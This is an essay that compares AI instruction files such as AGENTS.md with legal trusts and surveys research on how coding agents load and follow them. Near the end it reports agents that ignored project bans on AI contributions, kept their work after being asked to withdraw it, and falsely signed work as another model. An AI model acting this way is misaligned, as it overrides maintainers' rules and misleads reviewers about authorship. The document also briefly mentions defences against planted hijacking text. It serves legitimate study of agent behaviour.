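# Can text and code left in a repository durably steer the AI agents that later read it? A comparison with trusts and perpetuities

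## What instruction files and trusts are

An instruction file is a text file that people keep beside a program's source code to tell AI coding agents how to work on that program. The best-known name is AGENTS.md. A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person transfers property to another, who must manage it on terms the first person set, often long after that person has died. The two have no common history, but in both, someone writes down how things should go, leaves, and then depends on strangers who read the words. Lawyers have worked on this problem for centuries, far longer than the few years that programmers have been writing for agents.

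### Repositories, agents and memory

A repository stores a software project's code, its other files and what GitHub's *About repositories* calls "each file's revision history". That history consists of commits. Each commit records a change to one or more files, who made it and when, and according to GitHub's *Commits* it also has a unique ID and a short message describing the change. A deleted line therefore stays in the history, but a reader who opens the file today won't see it.

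A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is such a model working through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

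The software around the model is called the harness. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex CLI are two examples. The harness can affect how well the model performs. Bonamy and Choi (2026) report in *Codex as a platform* that the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

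The harness mainly manages context, which is all the text a model has before it when it produces its next output. Context includes the user's request, the files the agent has opened, and the results of its commands. Every model has a limit, called the context window, on input and output combined. When a long session approaches this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues.

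Nothing in this loop gives the model a memory of its own. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire conversation with every request because each request is stateless, meaning that it doesn't rely on anything the server kept from the one before. This repetition serves as the model's memory within a session, but it doesn't carry over to the next. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change while it works, and Anthropic's documentation states that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. Two things carry knowledge between sessions: instruction files that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself when users correct it. If a colleague explains a rule to an agent on Monday and nobody stores it, an agent that starts a new session on Tuesday won't have it.

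This is why stored text matters. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, call instruction files a "persistent long-term memory" for the agent. The description fits, except that a person who remembers a rule usually also remembers something of how it came about, while the agent has only the written rule. In-context steering is the general term for changing what a model does through text it reads while working, without changing its weights.

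### One line and three places to put it

Suppose a maintainer, the person in charge of a software project, runs a small open-source invoicing program. She writes down the rule "store all amounts as integer cents", so that $19.99 is stored as 1999. She does this because computers usually hold decimal fractions in binary, where a tenth has no exact form, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Over enough invoices, these rounding errors can produce books that don't balance, which once happened to her. A year later she takes another job and stops answering mail about the project. The rule stays, and agents working for people she has never met read it for years.

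She could have put it in a comment, a note in the source code that the computer skips when it runs the program. A comment sits beside the code it concerns, and an agent sees it when opening that file.

Or she could have put the rule into a configuration, a file of settings that a program applies mechanically. For instance, she could have set a linter, a program that checks code for forbidden patterns, to reject decimal number types anywhere in the billing folder. Coding agents have many configurations of their own, and *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found distinct practices forming around different tools. Anthropic says that Claude Code enforces its settings whatever the model decides, while the instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md shape the model's behaviour without a guarantee. However, a setting can express only a rule that a machine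 can check, which includes "no forbidden number types in this folder" but not "never lose money to rounding".

The third place is an instruction file, which the harness normally puts into the context at the start of a session, before the agent has looked at any code. The file can hold any rule that fits into a sentence, but nothing guarantees that the agent will follow it. For both reasons, it is the closest of the three to a letter left for a successor.

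### How common instruction files are and what they contain

The AGENTS.md website describes the file as a "README for agents". A README introduces a project to human readers. An AGENTS.md file is ordinary text with simple marks for headings and lists, and the format has almost no rules and no required fields. One sample on the website includes the line "Single quotes, no semicolons".

Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, traces the format to OpenAI's work on Codex and stresses that other companies adopted it voluntarily. GitHub Copilot's coding agent began to support it in August 2025 (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). That December, OpenAI contributed the format to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Claude Code, which had its own CLAUDE.md, was the last of the big tools to support AGENTS.md. Zarzycki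 (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, dates that support to 18 September 2026. According to the AGENTS.md website, over 60,000 open-source projects now have such a file.

It is harder to judge what share of all projects have such files, because the answer depends on which projects one counts. Zarzycki examined every recently active GitHub repository in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like and which roughly measure popularity. In October 2026, 26.3% of these 22,854 repositories had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 projects to which agents had already submitted changes, and looked for four file formats instead of two. They found at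 least one in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. One would expect higher figures in a sample chosen this way. I find it more telling that between a third and a half of projects where agents demonstrably work have no file of this kind.

Projects that serve several tools often keep several instruction files. Zarzycki found that in most repositories with both a CLAUDE.md and an AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md only points to AGENTS.md. Where both files have their own content, they can diverge over time. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and judged 16.1% of them divergent. In Dawarich, a program for recording one's location history, AGENTS.md instructs agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome.

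Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues give the fullest account of what instruction files contain. They collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, all of which had at least five stars and contributions from agents. Two inspectors read a sample of 332 files and sorted the contents into sixteen categories, and a third settled their disagreements. The table lists eight of the categories, each with a paraphrased instruction or statement from a real project.

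| Category | Share of files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | The core tests take about two seconds; never cancel them |
| Implementation details | 70.8% | Use only ASCII characters in source files |
| Architecture | 68.1% | Business logic belongs in the folder `src/core` |
| Development process | 65.1% | Write commit messages in the imperative mood |
| Build and run | 63.0% | `npm run build` makes the production version |
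| Maintenance | 44.6% | Keep the names and arguments of public functions stable |
| Security | 14.8% | By default, only clients in the same workspace can reach a service |
| Performance | 14.5% | Avoid creating objects inside the drawing code |

The line about integer cents would fall under implementation details, and it would be typical in lacking a reason. Zarzycki used language models to split the census files into single statements and classify them. Of the projects with instructions, 98.2% had at least one rule, but 74.0% of directives, meaning statements with some binding force, came without a reason. The exact figure depends on the models' classifications, which only partly matched a human reviewer's, but the tendency to leave out reasons is strong.

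### Settlors, trustees and the departed maintainer

Suppose a widow wants her house and some shares to pay for her grandchildren's schooling after her death. She transfers the house and shares to her brother on that condition. She is the settlor, the person who puts property into a trust and sets its terms. Her brother is the trustee, who holds the property and must manage it on those terms. The grandchildren are the beneficiaries, the people he holds it for.

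On paper, the house now belongs to the brother. But under the Hague Trusts Convention, which the United Kingdom adopted through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, trust property is a separate fund, outside the trustee's own estate. He has the power and the duty to manage it according to the terms, and he is accountable for doing so. HCCH's *1985 Trusts Convention*, an outline from the treaty's parent organisation, describes the trust as an invention of the common law, the legal tradition that began in England. A trust may also serve "a specified purpose" instead of a named person. If the brother resigns or dies, someone else takes over as trustee and the terms remain, so the widow's terms may eventually bind a trustee who was a child when she signed. Lawyers call it dead-hand control when a dead person's wishes still control property.

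The maintainer is in a similar position to the widow. Each set the terms based on what she knew at the time, and could not explain or correct them afterwards. Each also had to rely on someone else to use judgment, because no list of terms covers every case. In this comparison, the code is the property, the agent is the trustee, and the beneficiaries are the people whose invoices have to add up.

The comparison with a trust is loose in places. Unlike an agent, a trustee is accountable for mistakes, ultimately to a court. A trustee also remembers earlier decisions, whereas an agent reads the terms for the first time in every session, so each session is like appointing a new trustee. Anyone with the right to commit can delete the maintainer's line without asking her. But nothing makes the line expire, whereas the law has traditionally limited how long a settlor can stay in control.

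Unlike a trust, some of this text has no settlor in the ordinary sense. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects with instructions had created them in a commit with an agent's mark, and 15.8% had text matching the output of a tool that generates such files. Four in five projects edited their instructions afterwards, so people may well have adopted the text as their own. But if a machine drafted a rule and nobody gave it much thought, it is hard to say whose wishes a later agent carries out by following it.

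### What durable steering requires

A stored line steers durably if it goes on changing what agents do, in the way its author wanted, long after the author has gone. For that, the line must still be in the repository when an agent arrives. It must get into the context, either because the harness loads it or because the agent opens the file. The agent must then follow it, which depends in part on the rank the line has against other instructions. And following it must still serve the purpose for which the author wrote it. These conditions form a chain, and one can write the chance that all of them hold as a product:

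P(success) = P(present) × P(loaded | present) × P(followed | loaded) × P(serves its purpose | followed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier links. If every factor were 0.9, for example, the product would be about 0.66, so a line with a high chance of success at each link would still fail about a third of the time. The factors also change over time, for unrelated reasons. Later commits can lower the first, a new harness can change the second, a new model can change the third, and the fourth depends on what happens to the business the program serves.

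Success in this sense is necessary for steering but doesn't prove it. Storing money as whole numbers is common practice, and a capable agent might do it in a repository with no instructions. To show that the line caused the result, one has to compare what agents do with and without it.

The last two links are easy to confuse. Suppose a company using the invoice program charges $0.0004 for each text message it delivers. An agent that obeys the maintainer's line rounds each charge to zero cents, so the company delivers the messages for free. The agent has followed her wording but defeated her purpose, which was to make the books balance. Another agent might store amounts as whole hundredths of a cent, recording the charge as 4, which would break her written rule but achieve her purpose.

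Her line has become a stale instruction, meaning that it was correct when she wrote it but a later change made it wrong. A compliance rate, the share of applicable cases in which agents followed an instruction, doesn't measure staleness. The first agent would score 100% and the second zero. The line also gives an agent little help in telling whether it is still correct, because the maintainer didn't mention the books that didn't balance. It is uncertain whether mentioning them would have made a difference. Zarzycki counted how rarely projects give reasons but leaves open whether reasons change what agents do.

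## How stored text reaches an agent and what rank it gets

The invoicing program's maintainer controls what her line contains and where she saves it. The harness then determines which file names and folders it checks, when it loads a file, and how it labels the text for the model. Harnesses differ in these respects, so the same line can be loaded at the start of one agent's session but never reach another agent.

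### Which files a harness loads, and when

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. Most versions date from July 2026, but the Claude Code source is a snapshot from March. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) adds detail on Claude Code from controlled runs with two versions from that spring. The table combines both papers' findings for seven harnesses.

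| Harness | File names | Instruction files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (spring 2026) | CLAUDE.md | Loads them when work touches the subfolder |
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md, or fallback names that a user can set | Loads those on the path from the project's top folder to the working folder |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | GEMINI.md | Adds them to tool output during the work |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral) | AGENTS.md | Loads them when the agent reads a file beneath them |
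| Hermes (Nous Research) | HERMES.md, then AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules | Adds them to tool output |
| OpenCode (open source) | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md | Loads them when the agent reads a file beneath them |
| OpenHands (open source) | AGENTS.md and .cursorrules | Applies them as rules for that subfolder |

A file's name alone can determine whether an agent receives the rule in it. In McMillan's runs, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md at the start of each session but not AGENTS.md, so McMillan had to add a line to CLAUDE.md that imported the other file. If the maintainer had saved her line only in AGENTS.md, Codex CLI would have delivered it, but that spring's version of Claude Code would not have. Zarzycki dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md to September 2026. In Dawarich, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different formatting tools, so two colleagues using different harnesses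 could have received conflicting rules for the same code.

Subfolders make delivery depend on the task as well. Suppose the maintainer keeps her top-level file short by putting the line in an AGENTS.md inside the folder `billing`. In OpenCode, an agent receives the line as soon as it reads any file in that folder. This works for most billing tasks. But an agent that creates a new folder, `refunds`, without opening any billing code won't receive the line, even though refunds are amounts too. In Codex CLI, whether the file loads depends on where the session runs. A session in the project's top folder doesn't load the file from `billing`, because that file isn't on the path. The agent may still open it, but then the text arrives as ordinary tool output.

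Some harnesses add their own conditions. Gemini CLI loads its context files only if the user trusts the folder. Hermes scans every instruction file for wording typical of attempts to hijack an agent and blocks the whole file if it finds any. If a maintainer quotes such wording in AGENTS.md, perhaps to warn agents about it, Hermes could also block her rule about integer cents.

Text that has reached an agent can also be lost during a long session. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Gemini CLI condenses the history once it exceeds half of the model's limit, and keeps only the most recent 30% word for word. A subfolder's rule that arrived early in the session, as part of a tool's output, then remains only if the summary includes it.

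### How harnesses combine several files

Codex CLI joins all the instruction files on its path into one text, from the top folder to the deepest. Deeper files take precedence only in that the model reads them last. Adding a file named AGENTS.override.md bypasses the normal arrangement. Gemini CLI merges files from the user's global settings, installed extensions and the project. Claude Code draws on files managed centrally by an organisation, the user's own files and the project's files, and removes duplicates.

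Hermes loads only the first file it finds, and it looks for its own format first. If a contributor who uses Hermes adds a HERMES.md with two lines about screen colours, Hermes will load those lines and skip the maintainer's AGENTS.md. Her rule in AGENTS.md is unchanged, and users of other harnesses notice no difference. OpenCode also stops at the first file name that matches. In both cases, a search of the repository would still find her rule, so its presence is poor evidence that agents receive it.

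### The order of the messages

A harness sends the model a list of messages, each with a label for its source, called a role. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe the arrangement in Claude Code 2.1.302, where the model receives the text in this order:

1. The system prompt, which Anthropic wrote for Claude Code.
2. A user message that Claude Code inserts on its own. It holds a short preamble, then the user's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to all of that user's projects, and then the project's CLAUDE.md.
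3. The task that the user typed.
4. Tool output, including code and comments, once the agent begins to open files.

The preamble tells the model that the instructions below "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that it must follow them exactly. Codex CLI 0.163.0 puts AGENTS.md into the same kind of user message, again with the personal file first, but without the emphatic wording. A plain heading labels the text as the AGENTS.md instructions for the project's path, and an INSTRUCTIONS tag encloses it.

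Both harnesses thus deliver the maintainer's rule under the same role as the user's request. The layout that Xu and Wu describe gives the model no information about who wrote the line or when. If the maintainer had written the same words as a comment in `billing/invoice.py`, the model would receive them later, in the fourth position, and only if the agent opened that file.

### Why tool output ranks low

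The model reads all of these messages as one long run of text. The harness can label the parts but can't force the model to give one part more weight than another, so model makers train the model to rank them. Under this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the model follows system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. The training guards against hostile text planted in a file or web page for an agent to find. But an honest maintainer's comment comes back through the same file-reading tool, so it starts with the same low rank.

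Low-ranked text can still influence an agent. Xu and Wu report from earlier work that agents will take direction from tool output when they have no instruction on the point, and may, for example, try the fix that an error message proposes. Models also follow the ranking less reliably than the word "hierarchy" implies. McMillan cites research in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal markers of priority.

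Xu and Wu use the hierarchy to explain why agents in their experiment mostly followed an instruction file over code that contradicted it. This is plausible, but they didn't test the same sentence in both kinds of message. Some of the effect may come from wording rather than role, because an instruction like "use print()" is worded as a command and a line of code is not.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about rank

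OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels of authority and a sixth category with no authority.

| Level | Source of the text | In the invoicing project |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec alone | Prohibitions that nobody can lift |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or system messages | Rules that OpenAI sets for a particular product |
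| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model | The harness maker's directions |
| User | The person using the application | The typed task, and AGENTS.md as Codex CLI delivers it |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can override | Habits such as how much to explain |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own messages | Code and comments that the agent has opened |

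Higher levels override lower ones, and at the same level a later message overrides an earlier one. If a user asks for amounts as decimal numbers, that request overrides the maintainer's file because it comes later. A user-level file is harder to rank against the maintainer's file because both sit in the same message, and the rule about later messages doesn't settle conflicts within one message. The Spec also allows a model to set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, which gives an agent some licence to question an old line.

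Under the 2025 edition, text in quotation marks or in a format such as XML has no authority by default, even inside a user message, unless unquoted text delegates some to it. This fits awkwardly with Codex CLI, which wraps AGENTS.md in an INSTRUCTIONS tag that looks much like XML. On a strict reading, OpenAI's own wrapper would strip the file of authority. The more sensible reading is that the heading outside the tag delegates authority to the file.

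The same edition supports that reading, because it treats some delegation as implicit. When a user asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act on AGENTS and README files "as well as relevant code comments". So the zero in the bottom row of the table is only a starting point, and the model has to judge when to depart from it. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. The model should also consider where the text is stored. An AGENTS.md in the current folder is likely to be more trustworthy than a `stuff.txt` among someone's downloads, and a random web page deserves no trust. By these criteria, the model should follow a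 comment about integer cents but ask before acting on one that tells it to delete old invoices before running the program.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the edition of 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that edition with an earlier version and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". That judgement is about the levels as a whole, so individual examples under them, including the one about AGENTS files, may not have survived.

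KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the Model Spec's new section on context, which covers files, tool results and memories of earlier conversations. Under that section, preferences that a model infers from such context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Suppose that the billing code has since moved to hundredths of a cent, but the instruction file still requires whole cents. The agent can infer the newer convention from the code, but it should follow the older line in the file, because that line is explicit and Codex CLI delivers it as a user-level instruction.

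The section also tells models to weigh the usefulness of context against the risk that it is out of date. This caution clearly applies to text that counts as context, such as the code, but less clearly to a file that the harness has presented as an instruction, even though that file may well be older than the code. OpenAI also concedes that its models in actual use don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so all of this describes how they are meant to behave.

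Anthropic's preamble in Claude Code makes a blunter statement about rank than OpenAI's heading does. It also goes further than Anthropic's documentation, which doesn't guarantee that the model will follow CLAUDE.md. The two are compatible, because a company can order a model to obey and still doubt that it always will. According to Xu and Wu, the documentation explains how Claude Code handles conflicts between two instruction files, but not conflicts between a file and the code. It does include advice to review the files periodically and remove outdated lines, but that advice is of little use to a maintainer who has left.

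### How a release can change delivery and rank

Since the harness maker chooses both the channel and the label, an update can change the maintainer's influence without anyone touching the repository. Mistral Vibe began loading AGENTS.md files from subfolders in version 2.19, so a previously unused rule in `billing` would have started to reach its agents. Claude Code adopted AGENTS.md in September, which had the same effect on a much larger scale. In the chain of probabilities set out earlier, the factor for loading can rise from near zero to near one in a day, or fall as quickly, and when it is zero the other factors don't matter.

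A change of product can make it harder to verify which files an agent loads. In June 2026, Google replaced Gemini CLI for consumers with Antigravity CLI, whose source code it has not published. Outsiders could check which files Gemini CLI loads by reading its code, but they have to rely on documentation and tests for Antigravity CLI.

A rule's rank sometimes follows from a decision that has nothing to do with the rule's merits. Hermes adds subfolder files to tool output so that the beginning of the prompt stays unchanged, which lets model providers reuse their earlier work on it and saves time and money. If Hermes runs an OpenAI model, a rule delivered this way falls under "no authority" by default, and its standing depends on implicit delegation. The same rule in the top folder may not fall under that default.

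Harness makers could also change the ranking deliberately. Xu and Wu propose adding a sentence to the system prompt that gives existing code precedence over the instruction file. A single release with that sentence would make instruction files rank below existing code in every repository where people use that harness. This would be an improvement where a file has merely fallen behind the code. But some maintainers write a rule because the existing code is bad and they want new code to be different, and their rules would lose force too.

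Harnesses have been growing more alike, which helps the maintainer. OpenHands reads the .cursorrules format of a rival tool, Cursor, and Grok Build, which the AI company xAI released in May 2026, supports AGENTS.md. She can make her instructions more likely to be read by adding a CLAUDE.md that only points to AGENTS.md, as most repositories with both files already do. These files cover the harnesses she knows about when she leaves, but if a later one looks for a different filename, somebody else will have to add the pointer.

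## How often agents follow instruction files

The next factor in the chain is the chance that the agent follows the maintainer's rule about integer cents once a harness has delivered it. Researchers have estimated this chance either by comparing real instruction files with the commits that agents made under them, or by giving agents the same task many times with different files.

### What agents did in real projects

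*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) matched 621 versions of instruction files with the 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were current. The commits came from 268 repositories and three agents: GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

A language model first split the files into 14,902 candidate instructions. The researchers kept the 6,552 that were explicit, required a concrete action and left a trace in the changed files. "Run the linter before committing" fails the last condition because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it. For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten scripts to check compliance. It also invented ten pairs of commits to test the scripts, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and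 its results largely matched those of another script. They obtained scripts for 4,123 instructions, but only 2,053 of these had a commit that changed the relevant type of file.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the applicable commits, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and the other 8.3% some of the time.

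Some of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and the 540 with only one could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain all of it. If agents had the same 60% chance of following any instruction in any commit, about 72% of instructions with three commits would be followed in some commits but not others, as would about 91% of those with five. Among the real instructions with at least five commits, 13.8% were followed in some but not others.

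### Why the field figures are rough

The scripts themselves are a bigger problem. One of the researchers read a sample of 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example as a requirement. If the maintainer had illustrated her rule with a variable called `price_cents`, a faulty script might report a violation for every commit that didn't contain that name.

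Such a script gives the same wrong answer every time, so it adds an instruction to the "never" group. If all the faulty scripts erred this way, they could account for most of the 37.3%. Other errors overstate compliance. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% report compliance by default when a commit contains nothing relevant. The researchers excluded commits that touched the wrong types of file, but a change to a Python file that is unrelated to money could still count as obeying the rule about cents.

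The scripts also check whole files instead of changed lines, so an agent that corrects a spelling mistake in a file full of old decimal amounts might appear to break the rule. Voria and colleagues concede that, although many scripts are lenient by default, others are too strict, and that they can't calculate the net effect. They therefore claim too much when they cite the lenient scripts as a reason to call their non-compliance figure a minimum.

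Differences between groups of instructions are somewhat more reliable, as long as the scripts err about equally often in each group. Agents followed instructions about implementation details in 63.6% of cases and those about testing in 49.2%, and this gap remained among instructions with at least three commits and among those with at least five. Agents followed instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, in only 34.0% of cases, but too few of these instructions had enough commits to confirm that agents followed them less often than the rest. Copilot followed instructions in 66.0% of cases, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex, but the three agents' files also contained different instructions, so these rates don't cleanly rank the agents.

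### Instructions that match an agent's habits

Even a perfect script couldn't separate obedience from habit, because Voria and colleagues had no way to observe the same agents without the instructions.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, suggest how much compliance comes from habit. They turned the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects into 823 automatically checked rules and ran four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks. In one setup, the prompt told the agents where to find the documentation and asked them to consult it. The agents tried to fetch it in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of its text in 12.6%, so most worked without the rules. The agents still complied with 51.8% to 63.8% of the applicable rules, depending on the model and harness.

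In the other arrangement, one local file contained all the rules. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points. The gain depended heavily on the kind of rule. For language and framework style, compliance was already 84% and rose by less than two points. For commit conventions, it rose from about 60% to between 87% and 90%. Commit conventions differ between projects, so an agent has to know the local rule. Django, for example, requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one.

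The maintainer's rule about cents is closer to the style rules, so a high compliance rate would be weaker evidence of her file's influence than the same rate for an arbitrary local convention.

In the experiment, about half of the violations in runs that solved their task occurred in what the agent did along the way, such as committing without first running the tests. The scripts in the field study had no access to such steps, which commits don't record.

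### A marker that never appears by chance

McMillan chose an instruction that no agent would follow out of habit. The instruction file required Claude Code to begin every new or changed function (a named block of code that does one job) with the comment `// @tracked`, and gave an internal audit system as the reason. A single session can produce many functions, and a program can check each one for the comment.

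The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly with the model Sonnet 4.6 on one small web project. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the marker. With a 250-line CLAUDE.md that had the rule near the top, 67.7% did. There is little doubt that the file caused the difference, or that Claude Code often failed to follow a trivial instruction.

McMillan then varied the files around the rule, keeping its wording the same.

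| What varied | Conditions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

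None of these differences was large enough to distinguish from chance. For length and contradiction, there is also positive evidence that the effect is absent or very small. McMillan calculated that the data were about ten times as probable if length had no effect as if it had one, and about nineteen times as probable if contradiction had no effect as if it had one (these ratios are called Bayes factors). For position and number of files, the experiment could rule out only differences above roughly six percentage points.

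The result for contradiction is surprising, because the AGENTS.md in those sessions had a rule against putting such comments inside functions. But the rule was general and didn't mention the marker, and McMillan acknowledges that a more direct contradiction might have an effect. The result for length is also limited, because some repositories have files of several thousand lines, ten times the longest one tested.

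The task did make a difference. The rate was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed old code, but it differed from the others in many other ways, so McMillan doesn't conclude that changing code is harder than writing it. The model and the project seemed to matter too. With the same file, Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, reached only 54.9%, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 56.7% on a larger project. The compliance rate for the maintainer's line therefore depends on the model, project and task.

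An agent can mention a rule without following it. Claude Code explicitly acknowledged the instruction in 9.7% of sessions, but 28% of the functions in those sessions lacked the marker.

### Compliance over a long session

The rate also tended to fall as a session went on. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower on average. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. If the decline were steady, ten more functions would change those odds as follows:

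9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06, and 5.06 / (5.06 + 1) ≈ 0.835

Compliance would thus fall from 90% to about 83.5%. But the decline wasn't steady, and it differed greatly between tasks. Compliance showed no overall downward trend when the agent added a login system. When it built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function, enough to lower a 90% rate to about 59% after ten more functions.

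About two thirds of the sessions had at least one function without the marker, and in half of these, the first omission came by the fourth function, so agents did not simply forget the rule late in the session. After the first omission, agents still marked 55% of the functions that followed, which shows that an agent can return to a rule it has dropped without a reminder. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, so it still needs to be confirmed in a separate experiment.

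These partial failures may help explain the sharp split in the field study. Across McMillan's main set of sessions, about 63% of functions had the marker, but only about a third of sessions had it in every function. A script that passes a commit only if every function complies would count the other sessions as failures. An instruction that agents follow most of the time could then be classed as one they never follow. This can't be the whole explanation, because most commits in the field study changed only one file and many were probably small.

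### Rules that tell an agent to stop

Besides rules about how an agent does its work, some projects have rules about whether it may contribute at all. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, collected such rules and tested four agents on 106 issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from 49 repositories. Each repository had at least one of four kinds of rule: a ban on AI contributions, a duty to disclose AI use, a duty to run certain checks, or a duty to leave a step to a human.

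The agents first worked without help. In other runs, the researchers quoted the relevant rule in AGENTS.md. Separately, when an agent broke a rule in an unaided run, they named the rule in one message and asked the agent to correct its work. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four agents.

| Rule | Complied without help | Complied with the rule quoted | Corrected after feedback |
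|---|---|---|---|
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Too few cases | 0–33% |

Agents failed to follow rules partly because they rarely read them. When the harness had not already loaded the rule, they opened the relevant policy file in 3.5% of unaided runs. Quoting the rule solved that problem and made disclosure much more common for three of the four agents, but it hardly affected whether agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of cases with or without the quotation, and GPT-5.3-Codex almost never ran them until it received feedback. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek's model also sometimes falsely signed their work as Claude, and a check that looked only for a disclosure would have accepted those signatures.

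Bans had almost no effect. When the ban was quoted in AGENTS.md, only GPT-5.5 ever refused, and it did so in 3 of 30 runs. When the researchers pointed out the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their work, GPT-5.5 kept it in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that add to their work and resist those that undo it, so they advise projects to enforce bans outside the agent, such as with automated checks. The pattern is clear for bans, but for steps reserved for humans the evidence is only nine or ten runs per agent.

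The way instructions are ranked may explain some of this. The user's task reaches the model after AGENTS.md, so a Codex agent that fixes the issue despite the ban may be following OpenAI's published ranking. This doesn't explain why agents kept their work after feedback, because the feedback came last. Still, a ban is an unusually hard case because the agent must refuse its own user to follow it, whereas a user is unlikely to oppose the maintainer's rule about cents.

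### Following instructions and solving tasks

An agent can follow every instruction in a file and still fail at its task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured both whether agents followed instruction files and whether they solved their tasks. They gave four agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real issues from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from twelve less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

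The files affected the agents' behavior. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. But files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the standard tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. McMillan cites the study as evidence that such files tend to reduce success, but the study's current version doesn't support that.

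Files written by a model also raised costs by 20% on the standard tasks and 23% on the new ones, while developers' files raised them by up to 19%. Agents that had a file ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code, which is roughly what one would expect if they were following its instructions. General overviews of the repository, which are common in such files, didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

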